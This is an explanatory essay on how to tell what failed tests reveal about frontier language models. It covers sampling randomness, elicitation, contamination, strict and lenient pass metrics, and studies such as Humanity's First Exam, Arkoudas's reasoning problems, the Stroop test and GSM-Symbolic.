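# Finding the limits of frontier language models by targeted testing, and what those limits show about general intelligence

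## What a failed test can and cannot show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these programs on enormous amounts of writing, code and images, and researchers call the most capable ones at a given time frontier models. Some researchers study frontier models by looking for tasks they fail. Some do this to learn where a model is unsafe to use. Others treat the failures as evidence of how far these systems are from general intelligence, meaning broad ability across tasks, including new ones.

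Two events in November 2026 show why the failures are hard to interpret. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran four machine checks of his own and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

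*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of questions that people find easy, includes a picture of coffee mugs, published on 24 November, with the question of how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from more than one company get it wrong. The model that found the proof may not be one of them, but they are of the same generation, so it is natural to ask whether they really cannot count mugs.

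### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." A common scheme keeps the everyday words whole and splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model therefore never receives the name letter by letter, and must answer any question about its spelling from input that doesn't show the individual letters.

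To continue a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives it, is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the tester or the company chooses. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Suppose that only two tokens are in contention, a right one with a score of 2 and a wrong one with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the right token comes up 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 2 it is 62%. A model that scores the right answer highest will still give the wrong one on a fair share of attempts.

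Designers choose this randomness. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes it from randomness in the computing system, which remains even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the system's randomness in *Beyond Reproducibility*. A chip rounds its intermediate results, so the order of operations slightly changes the total, and that order depends on what else the chip is processing at the same time. They repeatedly put the same questions to four models while varying the other questions that shared the chip. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The models were far smaller than frontier ones, but each ran on a single chip, and Fu and colleagues expected more variation when a model runs across several.

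Most frontier models also write out some working before answering. Van Duijn and colleagues recall that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved only about 15% of a set of grade-school word problems, and that results improved sharply once researchers prompted models to write intermediate steps. Companies now train reasoning models to do this without a special prompt. The steps help because each one becomes part of the text from which the model continues. An early mistake becomes part of that text too, so one unlucky draw can lead an attempt into errors that the next attempt avoids.

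A model can also fail a test because of its harness, the software that feeds it input, stores its memory and carries out its actions, such as running code or searching the web. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must put earlier results back into the prompt. When a system loses track of a long task, the fault may be in the harness.

### Three explanations of a failure

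A failure is a wrong or missing answer on one attempt, while a limit is a failure that persists under every reasonable wording, set-up and number of attempts. Researchers look for limits with probes, which are tasks they choose or build to test whether a model has one ability. The picture of mugs is a probe for counting objects that share a visible feature. When a model gives the wrong count, it may lack the ability, have it only unreliably, or have it but fail because of how it was tested.

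Unreliability is the easiest of these to reason about because it requires only arithmetic. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5%, the customary threshold, and solving for $p$ gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after those failures. After one failure it is 95%, so we learn very little from a single wrong answer about how often the model would be right. After four failures it is still 53%, and it drops to 3% only after about a hundred.

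Repeating one question also does not show how a model would perform on similar questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats an isolated error on a formal mathematics problem as an observation that still needs a diagnosis. A model would have to fail consistently on problems of similar structure to show a weakness in mathematical reasoning.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability therefore needs failures that are both frequent and broad. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) comes fairly close to providing it. It tested six frontier models of mid-2026 on 85 visual questions across 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly and scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Each task had only five questions, though, and by the arithmetic above, a model that gets none of five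 right could still plausibly have a success rate of up to 45%. Eleven such zeros are much harder to attribute to bad luck than one, but they are evidence only about GPT-5.5, because the six models succeeded on largely different questions and stronger models have come out since.

A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. The question may be ambiguous, the scoring program may fail to find the answer in the model's reply, or the answer key may be wrong, so that a correct answer is marked as a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or unphysical.

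Missing answers cause a similar problem. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) counts refusals, timeouts, cut-off replies and malformed replies as failures, and it had to try two versions of three Claude models because the first attempts produced so many refusals. This scoring mattered little for the paper's own purpose, since a correlation of −0.79 did not change when the affected models' non-answers were treated as missing. It would matter more in an argument about what a model cannot do, because a refusal is not evidence of inability.

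A test can also fail to bring out a capability the model has. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, memory, repeated attempts or further training. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of running an automated evaluation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small shortfalls in elicitation compound. If a test falls short in nine respects and each shortfall leaves 95% of the model's performance, the combined result is 63%. At 90% each, it is 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real shortfalls interact and partly compensate for one another, so these figures are only an illustration.

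The three explanations predict different results. If the ability is unreliable, repeating the question will produce some right answers. If the test hides the ability, repetition may change nothing, while a better prompt or a corrected answer key may raise the score a lot. If the model lacks the ability, it should keep failing whether the question is repeated or the test is fixed. A failure can also have more than one cause. For example, a model that counts unreliably will do even worse with a badly worded prompt.

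### Why a success proves more than a failure

A correct answer shows that a model could solve the problem, at least in that set-up and on that occasion, unless the model memorised the answer, guessed it, or got it from a leak.

A model can memorise test questions if its training data contains them or close copies, a problem called contamination. An audit of 255 studies, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's ChatGPT models in one year. One remedy is to keep test data secret from model developers. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a testing programme that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

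Guessing matters most when a question has few possible answers and the model gets many tries. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and ten independent guesses include at least one right answer 94% of the time. For this reason, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses only questions that require an exact answer. Leaks happen during the test, for example when a model with web access finds the solution online.

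None of these exceptions applies to the Riemann proof. There was no earlier proof to memorise or leak, and nobody could guess 17 million lines that pass a computer check. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the success belongs to the whole set-up, including the mathematician, and the proof does not show how much each contributed.

A failure offers no comparable guarantee. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, its display on one occasion, and says that failed performance need not mean missing competence. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the same reasoning to security. A company's evaluation of its own model gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because an outsider with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of it.

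People often leave out a test's conditions when they repeat its result. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but familiar case in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. In the study's summary, the result becomes a claim that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. To see how common these problems are, Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that about half of the abstracts contain conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclose whether the reasoning mode was on.

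The median paper also tested models well behind the frontier of its day. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. The existence of this gap is more certain than its size, because most papers do not give the date of their tests. Among the 746 papers that do, and whose models have a score on the index, the gap is about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so some of the reported failures may well hold for the newest models too.

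A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks some ability. If the test had a 60% chance of revealing the ability, a failure raises the probability of absence to 71%. If the test had a 95% chance, a failure raises it to 95%. A defender of the model can always say that a better prompt might have worked, but past some point this amounts to refusing to count any evidence. The definition of a limit therefore asks for every *reasonable* wording and set-up, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which ones are reasonable.

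### How researchers classify failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey a large and scattered literature and sort what they find into three types. Fundamental failures are usually intrinsic to the design of the models and turn up across many different tasks. Their example is the "reversal curse": a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. Application-specific limitations are weaknesses in one domain where people expect competence, such as solving word problems of an unfamiliar structure. Robustness issues are cases where a model seems to do well until someone makes a small change that should not matter, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. (A limitation in the survey's sense need not persist under every wording and set-up, so it need not be a limit.)

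Song and colleagues also describe how the research tends to proceed. Someone finds a simple, intuitive test that a model fails badly, and others follow with larger systematic evaluations to see whether the failure is general and how much it matters. The larger studies are needed because striking examples are a biased sample. People share them because the model looks foolish, and they don't show how often it fails. Work on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, roughly followed this pattern. Early studies borrowed classic tasks from child psychology, in which one character holds a mistaken belief, and even GPT-4 struggled with them. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard versions, so researchers moved on to altered versions and long conversations, where models again performed inconsistently.

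The survey's categories overlap. It calls human-like cognitive biases fundamental and, in the same sentence, says they appear as robustness problems. It lists theory of mind under limitations but adds that these failures often produce robustness problems too. It treats counting errors as a problem at the level of applications, yet much of the work it cites traces them to tokens and other features of the design. The categories seem to overlap because "fundamental" is a claim about cause and breadth, while "robustness" describes a pattern of behaviour, so one failure can fit both.

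The survey also has no category for failures caused by the test itself, although it mentions a dispute over whether the design of one puzzle experiment lowered the scores. Many of its examples come from models that are now several generations old. Testing newer models can help settle whether a failure is fundamental, and Song and colleagues themselves call for a lasting collection of known failures that researchers would retest on the latest systems.

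People look for limits for different reasons, which call for different evidence. A hospital or software company deciding where to use a model needs its failure rate under their own conditions, but may not need to know why it fails. An ability that works nine times in ten can be as useless to them as no ability at all. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know the cause, since an absent ability may call for new training while a hidden one may need only a better harness. Arguing from failures to a claim about general intelligence takes the most evidence. A wrong count of coffee mugs is only a starting point, because the argument must show that the model has a limit and that this limit matters for the kind of generality in dispute.

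## Hand-written questions that people find easy

A question like the one about coffee mugs usually starts as a guess. Someone sees a model miscount things in a picture and suspects that it will miscount whenever it must count only the objects that share some feature. The tester then writes a question that needs this ability and as little else as possible. If the mugs question also required telling a mug from a teacup, a wrong answer could come from confusing the two or from miscounting. Next, the tester tries the question on several models, because one model's failure may come from a quirk of its training. Finally, the tester changes details, such as the number of mugs or which ones are steaming, to see whether the models still fail.

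### Arkoudas's 21 problems

An early and combative example is *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023), which came out in August, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Arkoudas gave the model 21 short problems in areas such as arithmetic, counting, logic and common sense. He made up most of them and altered the rest so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. He did not trust the contamination checks of the time. OpenAI had searched its training data for three random 50-character pieces of each test problem, a method that misses reworded versions of the same problem.

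GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems. Arkoudas asked it to pick two random numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them, so that it could not rely on a memorised product. It picked 1405 and 1421 and answered 1,996,025, but the product is 1,996,505. In another problem, a woman has her heart rate taken at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and dies at 11 p.m. GPT-4 replied that nobody could say for certain whether she was alive at noon. Arkoudas also asked for a case in which P implies Q, but P is true and Q is false of the same object, which is impossible. GPT-4 offered several cases, conceded that there might be none, and then gave an invalid proof that there was one.

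Arkoudas gave more weight to GPT-4's explanations than to its answers, since a model can reach a right answer for bad reasons. He argued that a person who made these errors consistently, under repeated questioning, would lack basic concepts such as logical entailment, rather than being competent but tired. He concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

Arkoudas warned that GPT-4 might answer the same prompt differently on another run, and said only that in his experience the errors tended to persist. This is weaker evidence of consistent failure than a count of attempts would be, and even four straight failures on a question are compatible with a success rate of about 53%. GPT-4's failure on all 21 problems is also less damning than it sounds, because problems written to expose a weakness are not a fair sample of reasoning problems.

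Some of Arkoudas's predictions have not held up well. He rejected as circular the reply that a model could hand its arithmetic to a calculator or a program, because deciding what to hand over takes planning, and planning takes reasoning. He thought it "naive" to expect planning from general-purpose language models. Models now routinely write and run their own programs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Simple sums also seem to have become a minor source of failures. When Kelly and colleagues built groups of easy questions around ones that models of mid-2026 had got wrong, only 3 of the 136 groups tested general arithmetic, against 13 for following awkward instructions. Multiplying long numbers without a tool is a harder test than the sums in those three groups, though.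 Arkoudas also confined his verdict to GPT-4 and held that testers would have to settle the matter separately for each new system.

### Counting the letters in a word

The best-known question of this kind is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The correct answer is three, but for a long time many models gave two. The mistake is easier to understand given how models process the word.

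*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical split of "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each token as a number, its place in the vocabulary. If the numbers were 1204, 377 and 9051, the model couldn't tell from 9051 alone that "berry" contains two r's. It can still learn this from its training text, which includes dictionaries, spelling lessons and words that people have spelled out. To answer the question, it has to recall that "str" has one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add them up. We do something similar when we count the letters in a word we have heard but not seen.

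For this reason, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than thought. They make this comparison while examining a common argument against attributing mental abilities to language models. According to the argument, a model with some ability should succeed on every task for which that ability is enough, so failing one of these tasks should lower our confidence that it has the ability. The argument doesn't apply to letter counting, because the task requires knowing how the word is spelled as well as being able to count.

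A tester can check this explanation by putting a space between the letters, which usually makes each letter a separate token. A model that then counts correctly could already count, and one that still gets it wrong has some other problem. Reasoning models can separate the letters themselves by writing out the spelling before they count.

Tokenisation does not explain every counting error, however. Arkoudas gave GPT-4 a formula with 27 negation signs in a row, and it counted 28, then 50 and 54 when he repeated the question. Tokenisers often merge a run of identical symbols into larger chunks, so the model may not have received 27 separate signs. But he also greeted GPT-4 in five separate messages, told it that three of the greetings had come from his girlfriend, and asked how many had come from him. GPT-4 answered four, saying there had been seven greetings. Merged symbols do not explain this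 error, because each greeting was in its own message.

Grzankowski and colleagues also urge caution because people fail predictably too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that people cannot check facts. Early and small language models often made the same mistake. Arkoudas had anticipated the comparison. He replied that most people learn to reason only through training, and that he would also say that a person who made GPT-4's mistakes cannot reason. The two sides disagree less about logic than about how widespread a model's errors must be before they count as more than quirks.

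Models do not always share human quirks, either. In a standard memory experiment, people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later wrongly believe that "sleep" was on the list. *CogBattery* (2026) gave psychological tests to many language models and compared the results with people's. It found that models accepted such decoys 45% of the time, compared with 77% for people.

### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

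Kelly and colleagues developed a procedure for writing easy questions. They started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which people showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise, like the one about Moses. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, also drawing on public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. A single pilot prompt often mixed several skills, so they labelled the skills more finely and ended up with 23 abilities.

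They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each aimed at one ability. A seed had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a frontier model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This process produced 321 seeds in May and June 2026.

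A question can meet the last requirement even if models usually answer it correctly, because five models with four tries each have 20 chances to make a mistake. If all five answer a question correctly 97% of the time, it still qualifies with a probability of $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. The seeds are therefore probably a mixture of questions that are difficult for models and questions that a usually reliable model got wrong once.

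The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes a family as one seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 prompts come with an image and 228 are text only. One public example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

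Four people also answered each seed, and Faisal reports that a seed was kept only if at least three of them got it right. On average, they were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. "Easy for people" therefore means that most people, though not necessarily all, get the question right.

### Success at least once and success every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, some of them frontier models and some smaller, faster ones. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. To report the results they needed to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably, and they used two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

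$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

A model that is right 97% of the time has about an 88.5% chance ($0.97^4$) of giving four right answers in a row, and a chance above 99.999% of giving at least one right answer in four. The model can therefore look rather unreliable or nearly perfect, depending on the measure.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so testers estimate the measures from recorded attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts were right, the usual estimates are

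$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. If a model gets five of six attempts right, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid the wrong answer, so pass^4, the strict measure, is one third. Pass@4, the lenient measure, is still 1, because every choice of four contains at least one right answer.

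A test has many questions, and the same average can hide very different patterns. Each of these three imaginary models is right 97% of the time overall:

| Where the errors fall | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every question | over 99.999% | 88.5% |
| Always right on 97% of questions, never right on the other 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, right 70% of the time on the other 10% | 99.9% | 92.4% |

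The model in the top row has no particular weakness. It makes occasional mistakes, and taking the majority answer from several attempts would remove most of them. The model in the middle row may have real limits, since repeated attempts never help on the questions it misses. It also has the best pass^4, so a high score on this strict measure does not rule out a missing ability. The model in the last row is unreliable in one area, which users could avoid once they identify it.

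### What the exam found

According to Faisal, the best models on a single attempt were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (97.8% correct) and GPT-6.2 Sol (97.3%), followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon (96.8%). All three scored higher than the human raters' 90.8%, although the human figure covers only the seeds.

The main score is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the lowest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

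These scores are higher than one would expect from the single-attempt results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get 16 right answers in a row in only about 70% of families ($0.978^{16}$). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a few families. If they all fell within the 7.6% of families that it did not clear, it would be wrong on roughly 29% of its answers there, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

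Rojas warns that small error rates compound when a model has to carry out many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a task with 23 independent steps would fail more often than not. But if the errors cluster, a long task that avoids the weak areas may go well, while one that keeps returning to them will go far worse than the average suggests.

The five best models all scored 100% on the lenient version of the measure, which counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once. Even the lowest-scoring model solved nearly all the families at least once. So the leading models' failures on the exam were mostly due to unreliable abilities, and few if any were due to missing ones.

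The unreliability is mostly visual, with errors of visual perception making up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Pictures appear in 58% of the exam's prompts, but even if all the other errors came from text-only prompts, the error rate would still be about twice as high on prompts with pictures. Extra reasoning before the answer also helped far less on visual questions than on text questions. This may be because the model misreads the picture at the start, so its later reasoning builds on a wrong description. The neon sign fits this pattern too, because models name the wrong colours even though the picture shows the individual letters, which a token does not.

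The ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern. Four of the five models on the selection panel came from Google and Anthropic, so the exam may contain more questions that Gemini and Claude get wrong than questions that GPT gets wrong. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, that would favour OpenAI's models.

### The Stroop test

Testers can borrow existing tests from psychology. In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink's colour. When the word "red" appears in blue, they are slower and sometimes say "red", because they read the word automatically and have to suppress it. Psychologists use the test to measure this control over attention.

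Patel, Wang and Fan gave the Stroop test to language models in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; final version published in *PNAS Nexus*, June 2026). The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When words and colours conflicted, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly on lists of 5 words, 57% on lists of 10, 22% on lists of 20 and 15% on lists of 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% at 20 words but only 24% at 40. People stay at around 95% even in sessions of up to an hour.

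The controls make this a better test than most. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy remained excellent when word and colour matched, and the models read the words almost perfectly. heise's *Stroop effect* adds that they named every colour correctly when rows of X's replaced the words. The models could therefore see the colours and get through a long list, but they failed when a word named a different colour. In lists that mixed matching and conflicting items, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero. Random guessing among a few colours would have done better, so the models were probably reading the words instead of naming the ink colour.

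Patel and colleagues concluded that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, is "fundamentally limited" in resolving such conflicts. Critics on Reddit objected that the models were out of date. Patel and colleagues had also run a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. This partly answers the objection, but those models are now more than a year old too.

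GPT-5 could also do the task without errors in its "Thinking" mode, by writing a program to read the colours. TechRadar considers this a clever workaround, not a fix for the weakness. That is fair if the question is how the network handles conflict, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants the colours named.

Wording could also be part of the problem. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a separate Stroop experiment that used the deliberately ambiguous question "What color is the word in this image?" Some models named the ink color, some repeated the word and some mentioned both. Telling one small model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, to ignore the written word lowered its accuracy, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the word. But ambiguity cannot explain Patel and colleagues' main result, because GPT-4o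 evidently understood the task when the list had only five words.

The results of *CogBattery*, which used a text version of the test, cast more doubt on the claim about the transformer design. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, and people's from 98% to 93%. The models lost about 32 percentage points more than people did. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this extra loss shrank to about 9 points, and only four of the nine models showed it. Because the weakness shrinks so much with size, it is hard to attribute to the design alone.

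*CogBattery* also included a go/no-go test, which requires responding to some signals and holding back at others. None of the nine larger models responded when it should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time. If these models could not suppress a response, they should have failed here too. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since the text version removes the time pressure that makes the test difficult for people. Still, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Patel and colleagues drew: the models they tested read words when they should have named colours, and did so more as the lists grew longer.

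### Questions chosen because models failed them

Suppose a model answers 99.9% of simple questions correctly. If a million people each ask it one, about a thousand will get a wrong answer, and the silliest answers will spread on social media. Someone who collects 500 of these failures has a test made up entirely of questions the model got wrong. The model's failure rate can't be calculated from this collection, because it doesn't record how many questions the model answered correctly.

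Humanity's First Exam has a milder form of this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% comes from families built around seeds that some model had already answered wrongly, and its error rate on everyday questions of similar simplicity is probably lower. The difference between the lenient and strict scores is likely to be inflated too, because requiring at least one error in 20 tries favours seeds that models answer inconsistently, and inconsistency widens that difference.

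Selection can also make a newer model look better than it is. The panel's mistakes show where the models of early 2026 were weak, but a later model may lack those weaknesses and have others that nobody has looked for yet. To keep the exam current, Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding questions chosen this way would make the exam harder, so a lower score on a future version would not mean that models had got worse.

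If a model repeatedly miscounts the mugs in a picture, that failure exists regardless of how the tester found the picture. But estimating how often the model fails on easy questions in general would require a random sample of the questions people actually ask.

Publishing questions creates a different problem, contamination, so Kelly and colleagues have released only 112 of their 544 prompts. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set of questions. Scale Labs, which helped create the exam, says this set is used to measure overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted specifically to the public questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones has probably seen the public ones or been trained on something very similar.

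An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam show only that models have become better at the kinds of questions it contains. That may be true, but the scores alone cannot show it, because a model that had become more capable in general would also score higher. Testing models on new questions of a different kind would help distinguish between these explanations.

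Contamination casts doubt on successes much more than on failures. If a model still gets a published question wrong, it has failed despite any help from its training data. But a model that now says "strawberry" has three r's may be repeating an answer from its training data, since the question became famous. Arkoudas's problems have been online with their answers since 2023, so a current model that multiplies 1405 by 1421 correctly could be repeating his correction. A tester who wants to know whether it can multiply should change the numbers.

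## Controlled changes to problems that models already solve

A perturbation is a controlled change that should leave a task's answer or its difficulty the same, such as replacing the numbers in a published problem. The tester perturbs problems that a model already solves and compares its results on the original and changed versions. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the answer or relies on a familiar detail of the problem should do worse on the changed version.

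The tester has to run the original problems more than once. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem and the tester keeps only the ones it solved on the first try, the model will fail about a fifth of those on the second try even if the problems are unchanged.

Comparing the model's answers to each problem before and after the change also makes a small drop in score easier to interpret. Suppose a model's score on 100 problems falls from 90 to 85. If five problems went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. The same five-point drop could also occur if 12 problems went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, and chance alone would produce a result at least that one-sided about 36% of the time.

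### One problem in four versions

Here is a school arithmetic problem with three common perturbations:

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker makes 12 trays of 6 rolls each and sells 50 of the rolls. How many rolls are left? | 22 |
| New numbers | A baker makes 17 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 94 of the rolls. How many rolls are left? | 42 |
| Irrelevant clause | A baker makes 12 trays of 6 rolls each and sells 50 of the rolls. Four of the rolls are slightly darker than the others. How many rolls are left? | 22 |
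| Reversed words | left? are rolls many How rolls. the of 50 sells and each rolls 6 of trays 12 makes baker A | 22 |

With new numbers, a memorised 22 no longer helps, but the multiplication is also slightly harder. The clause about dark rolls tests whether a model can tell which information matters, since one that subtracts them will answer 18. The last version comes with a note that the words are in reverse order. It contains all the original information, but the model must restore the text before it can solve anything. Each change can therefore lower accuracy for a reason the tester did not intend. (Researchers disguise planning puzzles in a similar way, by renaming the objects and actions. Changing only the instructions or the answer format around a problem is a different kind of test.)

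### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, came from a team mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They then tested 25 models, from small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

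Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%, but GPT-4o hardly moved, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. This did not restore the accuracy of models that had done well on the ordinary problems, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

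They suggested that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead reproduced reasoning steps from their training data.

### The dispute over the statistics

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged the new-number results in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied across the 50 versions. But if a model answers each of $N$ questions correctly with probability $p$, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of

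$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For Gemma 2 9B, with $p = 0.791$ and $N = 100$, this is about 4 percentage points. The actual scores varied by 3.

Ivanova and colleagues then tested each model separately. For 21 of the 25, scores on the original and new problems did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Three models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did better. Two of these four differences are doubtful because the table of results lists identical scores on the new problems for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, and likewise for those of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which looks like a copying error. The researchers found weak evidence of a real decline when they considered groups of models together.

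Mirzadeh and colleagues found statistically significant changes for nearly all the models they checked. Their test treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, while Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the chance that a model had been lucky on those 100. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant with this allowance.

Neither analysis compared each problem with its own variants, which is the main advantage of the design. Ivanova and colleagues could not do so because they had no results for individual problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, therefore ran 20 of the open-weight models again. In simplified notation, their fuller analysis was

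$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_t + b\,v + c\,d,$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer and $a_t$ is how easy template $t$ is for the model. The variable $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and $d$ measures how large the numbers are, by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the problem. For the baker's problem, $d$ is 3.6 in the original and 4.1 with the new numbers. If $b$ is clearly negative, the model does worse on new versions for some reason other than larger numbers.

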